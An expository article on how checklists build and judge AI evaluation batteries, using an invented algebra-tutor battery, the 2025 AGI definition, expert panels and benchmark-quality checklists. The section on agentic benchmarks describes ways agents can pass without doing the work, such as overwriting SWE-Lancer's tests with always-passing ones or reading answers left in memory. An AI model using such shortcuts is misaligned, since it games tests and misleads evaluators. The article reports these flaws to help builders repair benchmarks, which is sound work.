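# Checklists as criteria for AI evaluation batteries, and what passing every item shows

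## Batteries, checklists and two meanings of adequacy

An evaluation battery is a set of tests that an evaluator gives together to support one judgement about an AI system, such as that it can reason or that a school can let pupils use it. The word comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. There it means a group of tests that a person or group takes in succession, according to the entry *batterie de tests* in the terminology bank of Quebec's language office (OQLF). Evaluators use batteries because most of the abilities people ask about are too broad for a single test.

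Many batteries are based on a checklist. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, by the evaluation theorist Scriven (2000), defines a checklist as a list of factors, properties, criteria or tasks that someone considers separately to do a job. Some AI checklists name abilities that a system must show, such as the ten domains in the October 2025 definition of artificial general intelligence. Others name properties that the tests must have. In both cases, people tend to take a completed checklist to mean that something is "adequate", a word that covers two different claims.

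### Why evaluators use lists

The most basic reason to use a checklist is that even professional evaluators, as Scriven observes, often forget things that a systematic evaluation should include. A checklist also weakens the halo effect, in which one impressive feature influences the judgement of everything else. An evaluator who must mark a chatbot's accuracy separately is less likely to let its charm affect that mark.

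Checklists are also open to public scrutiny. Parents and teachers can read a list of what a tutor must do and argue with it, which they can rarely do with a statistical model. When two companies' products are tested against the same checklist, a buyer can compare them item by item. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, credits shared benchmarks (standard test sets with a fixed scoring method) with helping academia and industry agree on what counts as progress.

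Checklists also make omissions visible. Airlines require flight crews to work through a preflight checklist, and almost every item on it is necessary for safe operation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers a less strict checklist for people who build AI benchmarks, and recommends that they publish it with an explanation for each item they skipped. Neither checklist guarantees that its users pay attention. Scriven reports one pilot's opinion that some colleagues cared more about ticking the preflight items than about what the items meant, and that this created serious risks.

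### A battery for a tutoring assistant

A small invented case will fix the terms. A school wants an AI assistant to help thirteen-year-olds with algebra homework, so that they can later solve such problems on their own. It writes down six requirements:

1. The assistant recognises that the student has made a mistake.
2. It finds where the mistake lies.
3. It gives guidance that helps the student correct the mistake.
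4. It does not reveal the answer.
5. It leaves the student with a concrete next step.
6. It keeps the conversation on the exercise.

Real lists look much like this one. In *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which more than 50 teams built automatic graders for tutors' replies. The graders judged replies on mistake identification, mistake location, guidance and "actionability", the school's fifth requirement. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that four benchmarks share five signals of good tutoring, including withholding the answer and staying on topic.

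Each of the six entries is a list item. A test question is one task or trial that checks an item, and an item may have many test questions. The school collects a hundred conversations that stop just after a student's error. The assistant writes the next reply, and a grader marks it against all six items, so every conversation supplies a test question for every item.

Marking takes more decisions than the short list suggests. *GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic grading for tutors, words the second item as "Has the tutor correctly located where the mistake occurred?" and allows three answers: yes, no, and to some extent. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) gives its grader a paragraph of instructions for the fourth item. A reply leaks the answer if it contains the final result, any intermediate value, the name of the key concept, or a worked example with the same structure as the problem, and the grader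 must mark a leak when in doubt. Another evaluator could keep the same six-word item but count only the final result as a leak, and would then pass many replies that *EduFair-Bench* fails.

The school wants to know about skill at tutoring, which nobody can observe directly. This skill is a construct, something a test is meant to measure but can measure only through indirect signs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts constructs with criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as the share of replies that contain the final answer. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) draws a related distinction between performance and capability. The percentage of test mazes that a system solves is a performance, and it changes if someone swaps in easier mazes. The largest maze that the system can reliably solve is closer to a capability, since it should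 stay the same whatever the mix of mazes in the test.

Content validity is the degree to which a battery represents every important part of its construct. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 comparison with the nine criteria for depression in the psychiatric manual of the day found that the questionnaire covered six well, two (sleep disturbance and changes in eating) only in part, and one (agitation) not at all. The school could check its six items in the same way by asking experienced teachers to list everything a good tutor does and then looking for gaps.

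The pass rule comes last and turns the results on separate items into one verdict. The school sets a pass mark of 90 good replies out of 100 on each item and approves an assistant only if it reaches that mark on all six, which is a full pass. The school could have averaged the scores instead. According to *The learner who does not learn* (2026), tutoring rubrics commonly score each move separately against fixed criteria and take the mean. An assistant that scores 98 on five items and 55 on keeping the answer back averages 90.8, so it passes under an averaging rule with a threshold of 90 but fails under the school's rule.

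### Lists of abilities and lists of test properties

The six items form a capability checklist, a list of what the system under test must do or be able to do. A quality checklist sets requirements for the tests themselves. Bean and colleagues drew up one after reviewing 445 benchmarks for language models. They ask benchmark builders to define precisely what they are measuring, control for unrelated tasks that could affect the score, and check whether the test material has leaked into developers' training data. Such lists could draw on many recommended practices; *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 from 52 studies.

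For the tutoring battery, "the graders' marks agree with those of experienced teachers" would be a quality item. An assistant that fails a capability item gives the school a reason to reject it. If the battery fails a quality item, the school has a reason to distrust both the passes and the failures it reports, but no reason to think worse of any assistant. A vendor's claim that "the evaluation met every item on the checklist" could refer to the capability items or the quality items, and a buyer should ask which.

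### Two inferences

Someone who says "the assistant passed a battery that covers all six parts of tutoring" has made two claims and invited two conclusions.

The claim about covering concerns the battery. Full coverage means that at least one test question checks every list item. From this people infer battery adequacy, meaning that the battery is good enough to support the judgement they want to draw from it. The school can confirm full coverage from its desk before any assistant has written a word, and it could have had full coverage with a single conversation in place of a hundred. (Software engineers have a formal theory of when a set of tests is adequate, which deals with this inference.)

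When an assistant passes every item, people infer system adequacy, meaning that the assistant is good enough for a stated purpose or has the ability that someone claims for it. The evidence for this inference is the assistant's set of results.

Either kind of adequacy can occur without the other. A very good battery may show that an assistant finds the student's mistake in only 60 out of 100 conversations. A very good assistant may pass a battery of just one conversation, which gives the school almost no evidence that it bought the right product.

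Both kinds of adequacy also depend on the claim being made. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning in mathematics, which also draws on common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems do little to measure these. Stanford HAI summarizes the issue as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

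The school's six items describe how the assistant behaves, but the school's purpose is for students to learn. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) distinguishes whether a change to a tutor alters the help students receive from whether the altered help improves their learning. Passing all six items is direct evidence about the help, but drawing conclusions about learning requires further assumptions.

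### Five premises behind a full pass

The inference from a full pass to an adequate system can be written out as an argument. The assistant passed every item; therefore it is good enough for the school's purpose. As it stands this does not follow. The missing premises are these:

1. The list omits nothing that the purpose requires.
2. Each item on the list is something that the purpose requires.
3. Each test measures its item.
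4. The pass rule combines the results correctly.
5. The results hold in the conditions of use.

Neagu and colleagues describe scaffolding as graduated support that is withdrawn as the learner improves, but none of the six items mentions withdrawal. An assistant could pass them all, give as many hints at the end of the school year as at the start, and leave students unable to work alone. *StudentBench* (2026), which holds that a learning assistant "should be judged by what students can do without it", cites a 2025 finding that unguarded AI help raised students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their later performance without help. Yet of the 88 studies coded in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching and only 34 reported any later outcome for the learner or the task.

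Scriven looks for omissions in a checklist by imagining something that has every property on the list and asking whether it could still be poor. His own draft list for wristwatches was incomplete because a watch could have every property on it and still be nearly impossible to reset, which would make it a poor watch for a traveller who crosses time zones.

An item that the purpose does not require causes a different problem. An assistant that has learned never to reveal an answer gets a perfect mark on the fourth item, but this behavior is a fault when a student has finished an exercise and only wants to check the result, because the assistant will refuse to confirm it. An item that is merely irrelevant, such as greeting students by name, is less harmful. If an assistant must pass every item, the school can still infer from a full pass that the assistant is good, but it can no longer infer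 from a failure that the assistant is bad, since it may reject a good tutor for not greeting students. If the marks are averaged, the irrelevant item weakens both inferences, since marks for greetings can also make up for missing skill.

A test can fail to measure its item because of its questions or its grader. If the student's error is in the last line of work in 95 of the hundred conversations, an assistant that always points to the last line passes the second item without being able to find mistakes. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) cites evidence that when researchers used Prometheus2, a language model from 2024, to judge tutoring replies, its marks correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human labels. In the competition that Kochmar and colleagues describe, the best automatic graders reached 71.81 for mistake identification and 58.34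 for guidance on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 100 is perfect. Newer graders may well do better, but the school would still have to compare its grader's marks with teachers' marks before trusting them.

Even the strict pass rule can combine results badly. A mark of 90 on each item allows ten faulty replies per item. If the faults on the six items all fall in different conversations, sixty of the hundred replies contain a fault, yet the assistant still passes every item. Whether forty clean replies are enough depends on how much the faults harm a student, which the marks do not measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the general point that someone must defend the choice and weighting of a composite score's components, and that statistical fit cannot replace that defence.

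The remaining issue is the conditions of use. Burden argues that to call a system fit for purpose is to predict that it will perform acceptably on future instances of the task. The students in the school's hundred conversations are cooperative, but its actual students may be tired and want to be done. Neagu and colleagues scored 9,490 tutoring chats from nine datasets and found that students in real deployments took up a chatbot's guidance less than is assumed in benchmarks, and frequently bypassed it to pursue their own goals. In one chat on a self-study platform for university science students, the chatbot kept giving hints and asking guiding questions until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then gave it. That chatbot could have earned full marks for withholding the answer in the school's battery, because no student there insists on getting it.

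## How lists of required capabilities are made

The school wrote down its six tutoring requirements without following any particular method. Teams that publish capability checklists usually start by deciding what the list is for and where its items will come from. They split items that combine different abilities and merge items that overlap. Then they write or borrow tests for each item, set pass marks and decide how much each item counts towards the total. Two competent teams can make different choices at any of these steps, and their lists can then rate the same system differently.

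Items usually come from a theory of human abilities, expert judgement, or an analysis of the tasks the system will do. The October 2025 definition of AGI took its ten domains from theory, but the theory left many decisions open.

### Fixing the purpose

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This is a much lower standard than the combined knowledge of all human experts. In science, for example, the list requires only the partial grasp that one such adult would have, not knowledge of every branch. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators. They also left out specialised know-how of economic value, and they do not offer the resulting score as a direct predictor of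 automation.

An employer deciding whether an AI can take over stock control in a warehouse would need a different list. The AGI definition includes keeping a musical beat, which the employer has little reason to care about, but not using the company's stock database, which matters a great deal for the job.

### A theory of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues drew their items from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take thirty short tests. Those who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, but their scores are less closely related to how well they can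 rotate shapes in their heads. A psychologist can infer from this pattern that the two repetition tests draw on one ability and the rotation test on another.

Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, describes the three levels of CHC theory. The top level is a single general factor, *g*. Below it are ten broad abilities, such as fluid intelligence and visual processing, and each of these covers many narrow ones, such as the ability to link two previously unrelated pieces of information. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major clinical intelligence tests moved towards CHC designs in the late 1990s and 2000s, so anyone who takes checklist items from the theory can also draw on decades of tests.

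Three of the ten domains in the AGI definition concern memory: working memory, the storage of long-term memories, and their retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, speed, and visual and auditory processing. These domains differ slightly from the ten broad abilities that Hernández-Orallo lists. His list has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories and two for speed (processing speed and reaction time). Hendrycks and colleagues, who draw on later versions of the theory, have two domains for long-term memory and one for speed. If every entry counts equally, long-term memory makes up a tenth of Hernández-Orallo's list and a fifth of the AGI definition.

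A more serious worry is that the theory describes people. Hernández-Orallo points out that a taxonomy derived from human populations may group essentially different things under one ability because they go together in humans. A possible example is the auditory domain, where GPT-5 received all the available marks for transcribing speech and none for phonetic coding, which includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who can transcribe a lecture word for word can almost always hear a rhyme, so a human test can reasonably group the two skills, but for an AI the grouping hides a large difference.

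The ADeLe Team, researchers who developed a rival evaluation method, explain why running the factor analysis on AI systems is a poor way to avoid the problem. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. When every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the scores do not vary and no factor appears. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so an analyst with a hundred models like them would never discover that memory storage was something to test. The results also depend on which models and benchmarks the analyst uses. The ADeLe Team cite three analyses of language models, which found one, two and three underlying factors.

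### Splitting and merging

Hernández-Orallo describes a list of 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for both humans and AI. They drew on five sources: the broad abilities of CHC theory, the research areas of animal cognition, the main areas covered by a leading AI journal, an earlier set of "competency" areas for AGI, and the events of a proposed athletics-style contest for AI. They then matched synonyms and related terms across the five sources until they had a manageable number of abilities.

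The resulting list covers memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, conceptualisation and learning, quantitative and logical reasoning, modelling other minds, and metacognition (assessing one's own abilities and limits).

Their main rule was to treat two abilities as separate if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. The school could apply this rule to its own list. An assistant that has solved a problem itself might notice that a student's final answer is wrong, yet be unable to find the line where the student made the error. "Recognises the mistake" and "finds the mistake" should therefore be separate entries.

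The rule needs no data, which is useful when the systems of interest do not exist yet. But anyone can conceive of a system that adds correctly but cannot subtract, or that recognises cats but not dogs, so a list made by this rule alone could grow without end. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a tension between keeping abilities distinct, covering everything and limiting the number of entries. In practice, the wish for a manageable list stopped the splitting.

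Hernández-Orallo's list of 14 abilities and the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues differ in what they include and how they group it. Hernández-Orallo separates induction (inferring a general rule from examples) from deduction (deriving what must follow from given premises) because they plausibly rely on different mechanisms. Hendrycks and colleagues place both under on-the-spot reasoning. He excludes processing speed because he does not consider it a proper ability, whereas they give it a full domain. Navigation is a separate entry on his list, but in the AGI definition a system's memory for where it is in a space is one small part of working memory.

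### Tests, pass marks and weights

The AGI definition divides each domain into narrower abilities with example questions and, in many cases, a pass mark, because a name such as "commonsense" is too vague to test. For commonsense, a system must exceed 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and 80% on a set about ordinary moral judgements. For deduction, the pass mark is the human level of 86% on a logic benchmark. For adaptation, the system must make fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

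A system can meet some pass marks without having the whole ability. The science entry covers physics, chemistry and biology. A system shows proficiency in a subject by earning a 5, the top grade, on its Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Proficiency in any two subjects earns full marks, so a system that knows no biology can still score 100% for science. This fits the purpose, since many well-educated adults know little biology, but it makes a perfect score weaker evidence of scientific ability than the item's name implies.

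Rules about test conditions matter as much as the scores. To test memory storage, an evaluator might introduce the AI to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask which person was the botanist. The evaluator must ask in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Otherwise, a model could keep the introductions in its context window, the text it can attend to at one time, and appear to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because the system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

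They describe their definition as a collection of task specifications rather than a fixed dataset. When they name datasets, they "usually treat them as necessary but not sufficient" for solving the task. A dataset contains only a sample of the task, and a developer may have trained the model on that sample or something very similar. They advise evaluators to check whether performance holds up on rephrased or similar new questions.

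The detailed entries vary more than this general statement suggests. For theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) and planning, reaching the threshold is indeed necessary for credit, but the evaluator has to decide what further evidence would be enough. In arithmetic, however, scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is *sufficient* for full marks, provided that the system also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

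Each domain contributes 10% of the total, a choice that other researchers dispute. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the correlation need not hold for AI, and they chose equal weights because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most. The weights vary within domains. In the reasoning domain, induction is worth four of the ten points and planning is worth only one. Visual working memory gets four points partly because other domains already test some textual and auditory memory.

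The table gives the published results as a percentage of the marks available in each domain.

| Domain | Examples of narrow abilities | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, history | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Reading comprehension, English usage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 70 |
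| Working memory | Recalling a word list, following a long video | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story, retaining a user's preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding hallucinations | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Image recognition, visual reasoning | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition, musical judgement | 0 | 60 |
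| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 70 for reasoning consists of full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. A system takes them once in words and once in pictures. In each form, it earns one point for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles of human scores and two for reaching the 90th. Even the score for a narrow ability can therefore hide uneven performance, since GPT-5's two points out of four could mean either that it was above average in both forms or that it reached the 90th percentile in one and was below average in the other.

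The 30-point gain between the two totals came from seven of the ten domains. Reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing account for 19 of those points, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead for this reason, and recommend publishing all ten domain scores with it. A system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

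These scores date from October 2025, when the latest model compared was GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Neither figure shows how models released in 2026 would score, and the zero for memory storage comes from testing two older models under strict conditions.

### Expert panels

Someone who has no suitable theory can ask people who know the work. C. H. Lawshe, an American industrial psychologist, proposed a simple way to combine their answers in 1975. Each expert looks at a proposed item and marks it as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If *N* experts take part and *n* of them call the item essential, its content validity ratio is

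(*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is 1 when everyone calls the item essential, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. Suppose the school shows its tutoring list to ten experienced teachers, and nine say it is essential that an assistant locates the student's mistake. The ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8, so the item has strong support. If only two say it is essential that the assistant greets students by name, the ratio is (2 − 5)/5, or −0.6, and the school can drop that item.

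A given ratio is weaker evidence when it comes from a smaller panel. Eight votes out of ten and four out of five both give a ratio of 0.6. But if the experts had no real opinion and each tossed a coin, at least eight of ten would call the item essential about 5% of the time, while at least four of five would do so about 19% of the time. A small panel therefore needs to be nearly unanimous before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for its agreement.

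Lawshe's ratio can help show that the purpose requires each item on the list, but not that the list is complete, because the experts rate only the items in front of them. All six of the school's items could earn a perfect ratio, and the list would still lack the requirement about withdrawing help unless the school had also asked the teachers for lists of their own.

Experts can also define the items and rely on test results for the evidence. The ADeLe Team, for example, fixed 18 capabilities in advance, and several experts contributed to a rubric for each, a scoring guide for how much of the capability a question demands. The team rate many questions against the rubrics and compare the ratings with a model's successes and failures. This gives them a profile of the model, which they use to predict how it will do on new questions.

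They tested these predictions on 15 language models using AUROC, the probability that the method predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model answered correctly than for one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the method scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The lowest score for any model on unfamiliar tasks was 0.73.

The ADeLe Team conclude that the initial choice of capabilities is not so important, provided that someone builds predictive models to find out which ones matter. They are promoting their own method, but its predictions show that their list captures something real about how models succeed and fail. The predictions are a weaker check for omissions, because leaving an ability off the list does not make them less accurate if no benchmark question demands it, even though that ability may be important when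 people use the system.

Experts have a larger role in the OECD's AI capability scales, published in June 2025. They decide which level a system has reached, whereas the ADeLe Team calculate levels from test results. The ADeLe Team consider their approach more robust but accept that the OECD's is simpler and may suit policymakers.

### Analysing the work

An evaluator who knows what a system will be used for can start from the tasks it will do. These may be the duties of a job, or they may be set out in written instructions for an AI agent, in which case the evaluator extracts each constraint as an item. As sources for jobs, Hernández-Orallo mentions the American O\*NET classification, with more than 1,000 occupational titles, and the European ESCO, which covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills.

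People wrote these lists with human workers in mind. An employer hiring a lorry driver checks for a licence and assumes the driver can understand instructions. Job descriptions therefore focus on what distinguishes one applicant from another and leave out what nearly all adults can do. An AI may have the specialist knowledge but lack one of these unlisted basic abilities.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues tried to fill this gap by combining theory with task analysis in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They started with 18 abilities from psychometrics and cognitive science that most adults share, including working memory, planning, language, and object permanence (realising that things continue to exist when out of sight). They used workers to find out how much each ability matters.

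Each ability has a one-sentence definition and a rubric with six levels of demand, from 0 (the task does not require it) to 5 (the task requires a very high level of it). For example, solving a Sudoku by yourself requires no theory of mind, while working out that a child is crying because she dropped her ice cream requires a very low level.

Prunty and colleagues then assembled 19,576 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much of each ability every question demands. They kept an ability only if the two sets of ratings agreed well enough. One measure of agreement was rank correlation, which is 1 when both raters put the questions in the same order of difficulty and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The 16 abilities they kept had correlations between 0.38 and 0.81. The correlation was only 0.09 for "attention and inhibitory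 control" and −0.03 for prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned. Prunty and colleagues dropped these two abilities because they could not measure them without consistent ratings of which questions were harder.

The choice of measure mattered here. The two models' ratings for prospective memory were within one level of each other on 82% of questions, compared with 74% for cognitive flexibility and 77% for working memory, both of which stayed on the list. Ratings can easily be this close if most of them cluster around a few levels, so rank correlation is probably the better measure. But both raters were language models, and their disagreement may reflect a vague rubric, benchmarks that hardly test the ability, or a weakness in the models that experienced human raters would not share.

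An ability's absence from the final profile is not evidence that the work can do without it. The employees in the study saw all 18 abilities and divided 100 points among those that mattered most for each activity. On average, about 93 points went to the 16 abilities that remained, so the other seven or so went to the two that Prunty and colleagues removed. For example, employers care whether an office assistant remembers to send a reminder on the day it promised, but the final profile has no entry for that ability.

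Prunty and colleagues reduced the 16 abilities to eight by merging those whose demands rose and fell together across the questions. They did this because questions that demanded a lot of one ability often demanded a lot of others, which made it hard to tell which ability a model lacked when it failed. They measured the distance between two abilities as one minus the correlation of their demands, and stopped merging at a distance of 0.5.

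Four abilities stayed as they were: episodic memory (for past events), semantic memory (for facts), object permanence and language. The other twelve formed four composites:

- *Social cognition* combines theory of mind with emotion perception and empathy.
- *Instrumental reasoning* combines causal reasoning with functional perception, which means seeing what role an object or piece of information can play in reaching a goal.
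- *Information integration and control* combines working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, and perception and pattern recognition.
- *Action planning and simulation* combines planning, procedural memory, mental simulation, and spatial reasoning and navigation.

Hernández-Orallo's rule would have kept many of these apart, since a system could easily be good at planning a project and very bad at finding its way around a building. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities may correlate only because the same questions tend to require them together, not because they are similar. A different set of benchmarks could therefore produce different composites. The merger also affects the employer, because when the study matches a model to a job, it gives every ability in a composite the composite's level. Warehouse workers gave extra weight to spatial reasoning, but the study takes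 a model's spatial reasoning level from a composite that also includes planning, procedural memory and mental simulation.

The weights came from 410 employees in six occupational areas. Each picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 adapted from O\*NET, such as checking, analysing data and building rapport. For each activity, they chose five abilities and divided 100 points among them. Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most weight in nearly every activity. Some estimates are based on few respondents; only about 20 rated coding.

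Few workers chose object permanence, metacognition or spatial reasoning. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people may overlook these abilities because they use them without noticing. If so, asking workers reintroduces part of the problem the study set out to solve. A person who puts a box on a shelf and turns away does not count knowing that the box is still there as part of the job. Object permanence was, on average, the weakest of the eight dimensions for the six AI systems in the study.

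The study weights abilities by how much workers said they matter for an activity, but it sets no pass marks for how much of each ability the activity demands. Prunty and colleagues therefore present their suitability scores as comparisons between systems, not as probabilities that a system will succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the six systems on all 18 activities, but an employer cannot tell from that ranking whether it would do any of them well enough.

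## Checklists for judging the tests themselves

Even a well-chosen list of abilities is little help if a system can pass the tests without having those abilities. Evaluators write quality checklists to catch this problem, which gets worse as tests become more complicated. Marking a multiple-choice answer is much easier than marking the work of an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to do something like fix a bug or rebook a flight.

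### Task validity and outcome validity

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), a set of 43 criteria for benchmarks that test agents. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, good practice in software testing, and their own experience of building benchmarks. Ten of the criteria cover task validity, twenty cover outcome validity, and thirteen cover how builders report their results.

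Task validity means that a system can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the system succeeded. A score reflects an ability only if both hold. Each can fail in either direction, and Zhu and colleagues describe cases of all four kinds of failure.

| Broken link | Example |
|---|---|
| A system without the ability succeeds | KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory, where an agent's program could read them |
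| A system with the ability cannot succeed | WebArena's practice websites limited how often agents could send requests, which stopped some from finishing |
| The benchmark records a failure as a success | KernelBench varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape, so some faulty programs passed |
| The benchmark records a success as a failure | OSWorld's checks looked for parts of live web pages that the sites' owners had since changed |

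Several task-validity criteria deal with shortcuts. Builders should keep the correct answers where the agent cannot reach them and clear anything left over from the previous task. Similarly, the AGI definition requires evaluators to switch off internet search during memory tests. ABC also recommends writing an automatic solver to show that a task can be completed.

The outcome-validity criteria depend on the method of marking. If a benchmark searches an agent's reply for the right answer, the agent must not be able to pass by listing every possible answer. If it inspects the final state of a database, it should check the records the agent should have left alone as well as those it should have changed. If a language model does the marking, the benchmark's builders need evidence that its marks are accurate, consistent and close to human marks.

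Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten popular benchmarks, gave one point for each criterion a benchmark met, and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

Some of the faults were large. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service, and 38% of its airline tasks ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking records unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100%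 without doing any of the jobs.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted this attack as successful whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this check inflated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points.

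They chose the ten benchmarks for their popularity and to cover every type of ability, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. Their treatment of τ-bench shows that the two parts of the list overlap. They cite the do-nothing agent as an example of poor task validity in one place and as a breach of two outcome-validity criteria in another. Both readings are reasonable, because the agent passes without knowing the ticket rules and the check on the records is too easy to satisfy. The fix would be the same either way, but the benchmark's score on each part of the list depends on which part the rater counts the fault under.

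Some researchers now apply ABC to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a study of whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results in science, goes through all three parts and names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap. Readers have to take the favourable entries in a self-assessment partly on trust. The admitted gap is more credible because the researchers had no incentive to invent it.

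### Common weaknesses in 445 benchmarks

A benchmark could meet all of ABC's criteria for task and outcome validity and still test too narrow a range of tasks. An agent might handle every τ-bench request correctly but do badly with an angry customer. Under ABC, builders address this mainly by stating what ability they are testing and why the benchmark is a good measure of it. The review by Bean and colleagues focuses on whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to test.

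The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. The model's choices scored an F1 of 84% against human labels on a sample of 50 papers, so the review probably missed some eligible benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

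Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

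Bean and colleagues turned these weaknesses into eight recommendations, each with its own short checklist. One is to choose test questions that represent the whole range of the task. Their example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score there does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.

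The advice to control for unrelated tasks also applies to the answer's format. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require structured output, which is itself difficult for some models. A model might solve a logic puzzle but get no credit because it misplaced a bracket. Benchmark builders can test formatting separately or let the model try again.

### Agreement between raters

Many of these criteria require judgement. One ABC item is whether the correct answer is "sufficiently complex to prevent guessing", and two careful people could disagree about how complex is sufficient.

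Bean and colleagues measured such disagreement by having two reviewers read each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Across 30 questions, the average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for lucky matches. If a question has *q* possible answers and the raters agree on a share *p* of the papers, then

κ = (*p* − 1/*q*) / (1 − 1/*q*).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by picking answers at random. For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means the raters agreed on about 76% of papers.

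This much disagreement can distort the percentages in a review. Two reviewers who each misjudged one paper in seven at random would also agree about 76% of the time. If only 5% of benchmarks followed some good practice, reviewers like these would report that about 18% did, because they would wrongly credit one in seven of the benchmarks that lacked it. But some questions are much easier than average. Reviewers can usually just look to see whether a paper reports a statistical test, so the figure of 16.0% is probably more reliable than the share of "contested" definitions.

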